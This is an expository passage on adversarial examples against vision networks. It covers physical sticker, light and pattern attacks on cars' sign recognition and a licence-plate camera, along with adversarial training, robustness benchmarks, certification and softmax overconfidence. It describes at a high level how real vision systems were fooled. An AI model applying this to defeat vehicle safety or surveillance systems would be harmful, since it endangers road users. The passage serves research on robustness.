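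The image resolution also differed. Each classifier received a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels. An attacker might therefore have to change more pixels to fool YOLO.

Eykholt and colleagues later confirmed that they had cropped every picture by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the stickers. They tested the art stickers again with a partly random crop that still included most of the sign. The success rate for the target label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the networks still gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

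Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, so running the pictures through YOLO, a detector, tested only whether the attack transferred. It couldn't show whether stickers designed for YOLO would work. Lu and colleagues accordingly claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to attack YOLO, an object detector, before the end of 2017. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, also describe ShapeShifter, an attack on the detector Faster R-CNN. Like RP2, it searches for a pattern that keeps working as the view changes. In physical tests, Faster R-CNN consistently mistook the altered stop signs for other objects. So detectors can be fooled too, at least by an attacker who knows which detector to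 target.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition software, so an attacker normally has to rely on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether transfer works on commercial cars. They used the detector version of RP2 and two later attacks, which they call SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Each attack is meant to hide a sign, so that the detector doesn't report it.

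The researchers tested four of the following five cars but did not reveal which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They designed each attack against either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, printed the pattern and put it on a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They then drove towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

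One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limit signs, and one could recognise both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They attacked each function using three methods and two source networks, making 30 combinations, and tried each combination three times. They counted an attack as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

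The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Its overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other networks.

Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign function. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the source network, and the other used SIB with YOLO v5. The same car recognised the altered speed-limit signs every time. Published transfer rates poorly predicted these results. RP2 had the lowest rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%, yet it reliably fooled this car. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and never fooled any of the cars.

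Three successes in three attempts don't establish a 100% success rate, since an attack that works 70% of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in three. The tests also measured what the car displayed, not whether it would have driven through a junction. They show that printed stickers can hide a stop sign from at least one recent car, even when the attacker has no access to its software.

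It is less clear how far the failures generalise. Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and assumed that a brand's other models behave like the one they tested.

### Why it matters that a car stores the sign

One reason for the failures may be that many cars store a sign once they detect it. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded to the missing sign in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

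A car like this only needs to detect the sign once. An attack that tries to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every opportunity the car has to detect it, whereas an attack that tries to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If $f_j$ is the chance that the attack works at opportunity $j$ out of $m$, and the opportunities are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m$$

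$$P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$$

Suppose a camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches, and the car can store a sign after detecting it in a single frame. If a hiding attack works on 90% of frames, the chance that it works on all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. But an attack that produces a false sign in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of producing one in at least one of the 20.

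Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote over the frames it classified. If the stickers had a 90% chance of fooling the classifier on each of 20 independent frames, they would almost certainly fool it on a majority. The same stickers could be very effective or nearly useless, depending on how the car combines its frames.

The 12% is probably too low for a real attack, because frames aren't independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the next. If the attack either worked on every frame of an approach or failed on every frame, its success rate over the whole approach would be 90%.

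To see how much storage could matter in practice, Wang and colleagues filmed printed attacks outdoors and ran academic detectors on the images. They measured how often each attack hid a stop sign at distances of up to 30 metres, then calculated the chance of hiding it for the whole approach, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Frames hidden, original network | Whole approach hidden, original network | Frames hidden, six other networks | Whole approach hidden, six other networks |
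| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The calculation depends heavily on the distances at which the attack is weakest. On its original network, RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, which was enough to give it a poor overall score. This seems too strict on the attack as a measure of safety. At 25 mph, a car covers 10 metres in less than a second, so if it first detects a stop sign at that distance, it may not be able to stop in time.

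In the same kind of calculation, creating a false stop sign worked much more often than hiding a real one. SIB's false-sign version succeeded 87.6% of the time on its original network and 64.2% of the time on the other six, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. The researchers didn't try false signs on the four cars, so the low overall rate of 6.67% applies only to hiding.

Storing signs can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks, because the only car that was fooled did store them, and one that didn't was never fooled. The cars' networks may have been too different from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for most of the patterns to transfer.

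### Light, shadows and false distances

Some more recent attacks on road signs don't need stickers. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labelled it as 80 km/h. Others have used shadows. An attack called GhostStripe uses LEDs whose flicker is invisible to people but produces stripes in a camera's picture, because the camera records the image line by line. Another attack uses reflective patches that change the picture only when headlights shine on them at night.

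Some attacks make a car detect something that isn't there. Electronic displays can show fake pedestrians or speed limits, and a poster on the road can make a detector report an obstacle. If a single false detection is enough to make the car respond, these attacks may be a bigger practical problem than attacks that hide a sign.

A brief false distance measurement can also fool a car. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of a scene. Simple repeating patterns made one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, and simulations suggested that the attack could work at up to 40 km/h. Unlike a stop-sign adversarial example,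 it produces a wrong distance instead of a wrong label and doesn't depend on a neural network.

Most of the evidence on vehicles still comes from recorded data or simulation. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and found that only a minority included physical tests. Few tested attacks on the step that combines cameras with other sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). About a third proposed combining sensors as a defence, but the review found that they often gave no evidence that this would stop the attack in question.

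### Hiding a car from a camera

In an August 2026 demonstration, the altered object was a car instead of a stop sign. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern. At Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, they drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. The pattern was meant to stop the camera's software from recognising the car, although the car would still appear in the footage.

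According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen had run about 31 million tests with a system that repeatedly adjusted a pattern until detection software failed. He said its patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. But he told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often doesn't beat several others, and that he was still looking for one that did.

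Swearingen said the test had proved that the pattern worked. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera had recorded the Toyota without classifying it as a car, but cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media hadn't yet released its video.

The video showed a less impressive result. In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported that the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the wrap only had to lower the confidence below that threshold, not produce a wrong label. With just the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

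Covering the windows also removes one of the features that make a car recognizable. To find out how much the adversarial pattern contributed, the team would have needed to test an ordinary wrap over the same areas, and Carscoops mentions no such comparison. The demonstration shows that this covering could defeat the camera in one test, but not that the pattern was responsible.

### Has anyone done this in traffic?

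None of the studies and news reports above documents a crash caused by an adversarial example, or a malicious attack of this kind on a car in ordinary traffic. That doesn't prove none has happened. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a collision in Arizona between a self-driving Uber vehicle and a pedestrian, but as failures of robustness, not as attacks. Khan and colleagues cite 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024 as evidence that incidents have increased as the vehicles have spread. They don't attribute the crashes to attackers.

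## How robust are the best classifiers now?

An ordinary image classifier gets almost every picture wrong under a strong white-box attack, even when the changes are small. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Its robust accuracy is 0.0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels, a budget usually written as 8/255. The best network on the leaderboard reaches 73.71% at the same budget. Like nearly all the high scorers, it uses adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training.

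### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

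The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For each small batch of pictures, the training program runs this attack against the current network, computes the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The adjustment makes the old adversarial examples out of date, so the next batch needs a new attack. Some versions also train on the unaltered pictures. Durgule, for example, gave the ordinary and adversarial losses equal weight.

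Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one. Training with a one-step attack saves time, but the network may still fail against a multi-step one, as Inception v3 did.

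### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many early defences required much less computation, and most attacks of the time failed against them. But these defences often only deprived the attacker of a useful gradient and left the decision boundary where it was, which is called gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the levels are only 17 brightness steps apart, so a change of eight steps can push most values to a neighbouring level. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker could find some by attacking a similar network without the rounding and relying on transfer.

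Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner drew attention to the problem in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attacker can get around such a defence by running the picture through it as usual, but computing the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced the step that blocks it. For the rounding defence, the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

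Averaging over a defence's added noise can make an attack much more effective. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 pictures after adding noise and then applying a filter that smooths a picture while keeping its edges. The network's robust accuracy was 36.5% against a standard maximum-change attack but 18.9% against one that averaged over the noise.

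A useful gradient doesn't prove that a network is robust. Durgule found that adversarially trained networks for classifying pictures of clothing could have very different robust accuracies even though the attack's average loss rose in much the same way and its gradients stayed about as consistent from step to step.

### How RobustBench tests a defence

When research teams choose their own attacks, a weak attack can make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of differences between logits, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision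 boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes without using a gradient. An image counts as correctly labelled only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

According to *RobustBench*, a large study found that almost every defence had a lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally published. Three published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now have a robust accuracy below 0.3%, even though each labels about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly.

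The *RobustBench* leaderboard also restricts which defences can enter. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, use no randomness when classifying, and not solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a provable guarantee.

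Even a good standard attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because it can miss adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that correctly labeled 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images. Under a basic PGD attack, it still labeled 29 correctly. A self-adjusting version of PGD reduced that to 27, and adding the second loss reduced it to 26.

Attacks designed for a particular defence have lowered several of the leaderboard's scores. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. An attack that used an approximate gradient reduced this to 73.10%. Another defence, built on a type of network called a neural ODE, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, partly because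 of extra runs of Square Attack. Square Attack can't see the gradient, so it has less information than attacks that can, and beating them is a warning sign.

### The current records

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% in 2024. They used 300 million synthetic images in training, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, researchers usually allow a change of four brightness levels, or 4/255. The best network in RobustBench's ImageNet table reaches 59.68%. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues reported 71.0% under AutoAttack with a training method called AdvXL, but the table doesn't include their network.

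| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in RobustBench's table | 78.62% | 59.68% |
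| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

This is real progress, but attackers can still fool these networks on many pictures. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can change the label of about 21% of the pictures that the record network would otherwise get right. For the AdvXL network on ImageNet, the figure is about 15%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large and the tasks differ.

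Published results for the best networks don't always agree. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of the leaderboard, gives the highest robust accuracy in its text as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Its figure captions give 64% for both datasets and appear to be wrong. The values in the text are for MeanSparse under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench gives lower values, 73.10% and 58.92%, because it reports the result of the strongest known attack.

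The CIFAR-10 record has hardly moved since 2024. Stalder and colleagues combined their noise and filter with adversarial training and reached 74.32% under AutoAttack, using about 35% of the training computation of the record network. Their result fell to 73.00%, slightly below the record, under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. They suspect that some of their method's apparent advantage against larger perturbations comes from gradient masking by the filter. The method still improved robust accuracy against an attack they designed to skip the noise and approximate the filter, so masking probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A more specialised attack might still lower the score.

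### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. The earlier made-up example with two measurements of pandas and gibbons shows why. The fainter measurement was more accurate, but an attacker could easily reverse it. The best classifier for unaltered pictures uses both measurements and is right 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 8.7% if an attacker can change each measurement by 0.04. The best linear classifier under that attack ignores the fainter measurement. It is right 83.1% of the time under attack, but only 84.1% of the time on unaltered pictures.

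Bunzel estimated the trade-off for real networks by comparing 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table below includes CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Average gap to the best ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
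| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |

The first column of gaps is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the second also includes differences between designs. It is still a rough measure, because the accuracies of the ordinary networks came from other publications, which may have used different training methods, and about half of the networks were matched with a similar design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the gap for CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points.

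*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allows a more direct comparison because it uses the same three networks, trained both ways on ImageNet. With ordinary training, their clean accuracy was 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 9 points, or about a tenth.

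The best robust networks sacrifice less accuracy on unaltered images than the average robust network does, and users can choose a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record network's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

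Training a network to resist small adversarial changes can also make it less robust to everyday ones. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. Fog is a bad case for adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

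### What more data and larger networks buy

AdvXL is the clearest evidence that adversarial training benefits from scale. To reduce the computation needed, Wang, Li and colleagues trained the network mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Many of the extra images came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each altered image to its caption.

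The following table shows some of their intermediate results for vision transformers of three sizes. The robust accuracies are for a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255.

| Network size | Training pictures | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
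| Huge | 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on 1.3 million pictures, the huge network required more than three times as much computation as the large one, but its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher. The huge network became worthwhile when there were more training pictures. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so scale can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, although an ordinary network given the same resources might still be more accurate on clean pictures.

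The final network also resisted attacks that weren't used in its training. It was trained on perturbations limited only by the largest change to any pixel value, but its robust accuracy was 70.4% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2. This was about 14 points above the previous best for a network trained this way.

It isn't clear how much further robust accuracy can rise. Bartoldson and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it increases with the size of the network and of the dataset, but levels off near 90%, as summarised in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). This is partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too, so they no longer count as adversarial examples. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target for 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

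The current record is still about 16 points below the predicted limit. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of earlier adversarially trained networks, which implies that multiplying the training computation by ten adds about 4.2 points of robust accuracy. At that rate, reaching 90% by scale alone would take several thousand times the computation of today's best network, and more if progress slows near the limit. Better methods could change this estimate. The noise and filter reduced the computation needed for a given score, but their advantage shrank as the networks and training runs grew.

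### Are more capable vision models robust without special training?

A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures without being robust. The standard WideResNet on RobustBench has a higher clean accuracy than the most robust model there, and its robust accuracy is zero. But it is small by current standards, and models trained on billions of captioned pictures might have learned something closer to human vision.

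Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They included several versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, the similar SigLIP, and PaliGemma, which takes both pictures and text as input. The changes to the pictures were random perturbations, coloured geometric masks, added objects, corruptions such as fog, and artistic versions of the same subjects. They were easy to see and had no size limit. Each network's failure rate was the share of pictures it had labelled correctly before the change and got wrong afterwards.

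On average, failure rates were 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a network ten times as large. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these trends partly measure the same thing. The best network, DINOv2-G, learned from carefully selected pictures without labels and had a failure rate of 10.3%. SigLIP did nearly as well but used about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of pictures and captions collected from the web. Six people who classified pictures behind one of the masks were right more than 93% of the time at every mask strength, while several networks often did much worse even with the faintest mask.

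So more capable models handle visible changes better. These tests are weak evidence about small perturbations, because the researchers didn't use the networks' gradients to search for the worst change. A model can classify a picture correctly despite a mask chosen in advance and still fail when an attacker optimises every pixel against it. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP matches an enormous variety of meaningless pictures to almost any description, which suggests that it has the same weakness as ordinary classifiers. The AdvXL networks learned from captioned pictures much as CLIP did, and they are robust to small perturbations, but their training included an attack on every picture.

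### Proving that no attack can succeed

A proof avoids the uncertainty about untried attacks by giving a lower bound on robust accuracy. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has a classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If $p$ is more than one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

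$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the final answer. As in the formula for the two spheres, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the label "panda", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates "panda" from everything else. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the panda side, the original picture is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. Moving it by less than that leaves more than half the copies on the panda side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary can make the share of panda labels fall faster.

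The proof works for any classifier, however large, because it uses only the labels of the noisy copies. But nobody can know $p$ exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ at 0.25, the largest radius this test can establish is about 0.95.

That isn't enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a picture by eight brightness levels gives a perturbation of length 1.74. Guaranteeing that radius with 100,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, and the classifier would have to recognise almost every copy. More noise allows a larger guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. One remedy is to use a second network to remove much of the noise from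 each copy before classifying it.

Other methods calculate directly how far a network's logits could move for any change within the budget. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one network with such a proof, a small five-layer network from 2020. Its provable robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and it still labels 32.64% of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure must lie between those two numbers. The record network has no such proof, so its 73.71% is only an upper limit. In exchange for near-certainty about its robustness, the small network has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, less than half the record network's.

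## Why does softmax give high confidence to wrong answers?

Robust accuracy measures how often a network is right under attack, but not how confident it is when it is wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training cut a digit-recognition network's error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong labels was still 81.4%. Reducing the number of errors doesn't necessarily reduce the network's confidence in them, partly because of the softmax formula.

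### Softmax only measures a lead

With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

where $g$ is the lead of the chosen class's logit over the other. A lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. With 1,000 classes the winner needs a bigger lead, but not much bigger. A lead of 5 over every other class gives only 13%, while a lead of 10 gives 96%.

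Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 102 and 100. If a large logit means strong evidence for a class, an image with hardly any evidence for either class can therefore get the same confidence as one with strong evidence for both.

Multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 can raise the confidence but never lowers it or changes the label (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*). For example, doubling the logits of the cat picture from the first section raises its confidence from 84% to 98%.

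The softmax values must sum to one across the known classes, so the network can't output "none of these". With ten classes, the confidence, which is the largest value, can't fall below 10%. The network can signal that a picture is unfamiliar only by making its logits nearly equal, and ordinary training includes no pictures for which that would be the right answer.

### Why training keeps widening the lead

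For a correctly labelled training picture with a logit lead of $g$ over the only other class, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$. The loss is 0.127 for a lead of 2, 0.0067 for a lead of 5 and 0.000045 for a lead of 10. A wider lead always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero. Once a network labels every training picture correctly, doubling all its logits would reduce the loss on every picture without changing any predicted label.

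*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) works out the consequence for linear classifiers when some choice of weights labels all the training examples correctly. No finite weights minimise the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, while the boundary settles where it is furthest from the closest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result, noting that late training mostly increases the size of the weights and only slowly turns the boundary. As with the toy panda, larger weights mean higher confidence.

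The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but Wei and colleagues saw something similar in one. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average length (norm) of its logit vector. The length kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes.

The training method LogitNorm removes the incentive to enlarge the logits. It divides them by their own length before computing the loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing their relative sizes. In one example, an ordinarily trained network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one, while a network trained with LogitNorm gave 0.66 and 0.14. When the confidence threshold was set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures passed, 50.3% of pictures of house numbers also passed with ordinary training, compared with 8.0% with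 LogitNorm. This is fairly good evidence that growing logits cause some of the overconfidence. They can't be the only cause, because LogitNorm hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network reject pictures of scenes. With LogitNorm, 80.2% still passed, compared with 81.1% without it.

In principle, training with cross-entropy should make a network's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose a network can't tell 100 training pictures apart, and 80 are cats and 20 are dogs. The average loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 80%. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, with unlimited data, the minimum of the loss is perfectly calibrated. But a real training set is finite, and a large network can tell its pictures apart and fit each label separately. It ends up right about nearly all of them, so a confidence near 100%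 is well calibrated on the training set. On new pictures, its confidence stays high while its accuracy drops.

### Overconfidence in older and newer networks

The best-known measurements come from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had an ECE of 5.5%.

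Guo and colleagues varied the design and training of networks to look for the reasons for poor calibration. Calibration was worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values during training), or were trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues didn't claim that these were causes. Late in the training of one ResNet, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same pictures got worse. The loss, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the network was probably making fewer mistakes but becoming more confident in those it still made. They concluded that the network had gained accuracy at the expense of good probabilities.

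*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this trade isn't necessary. The researchers found that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated around the 60th of 200 passes through the data. By the end of training, the network was almost as confident about the pictures it had been unsure of at that stage as it was about the rest. The researchers then retrained networks with a penalty for departing from what the early network had learned. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE from 9.2% to 1.3% and raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.7%. With a network from late in training as the reference instead, the ECE was 6.2%.

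Overconfidence on familiar pictures is also less widespread than it seemed in 2017. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks and found that some of the most accurate, including vision transformers, were much better calibrated than those Guo and colleagues studied. For one family of networks, raising the number of pretraining pictures from 1.3 million to 300 million had no consistent effect on calibration. They suspected that architecture mattered more.

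Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. The study didn't isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data or the techniques used to prevent overfitting. The results also didn't hold on four medical image datasets, where convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than transformers.

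Label smoothing, a technique against overfitting, replaces the 100% target for the correct class with a lower one, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the lead widens. With two classes and a target of 95%, the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.9 and rises beyond it. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing lowered a ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.2% to 4.0% but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 3.4% to 3.7%.

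Softmax doesn't force a network to be overconfident on images similar to its training data. Images unlike the training data are harder to handle, because the training loss doesn't measure how the network performs on them.

### What happens far from the training data

Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, with a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

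$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if no region's $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

Increasing α moves $αx$ in a straight line away from the all-black picture. Along almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class eventually gets arbitrarily close to 100%. This requires only that no two rows of the matrix mapping inputs to logits in a region are identical. If two rows were identical, the difference between those two classes' logits would be constant throughout the region, which Hein and colleagues found hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

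The proof uses the fact that each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each class's logit changes linearly with α, with slope $v_k \cdot x$. Because the rows differ, a single class has the largest slope, except on a set of inputs of measure zero. That class's lead over every other class grows linearly with α, so its softmax value approaches one.

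Suppose, for example, that the last region starts before α = 1 and that the logits there are

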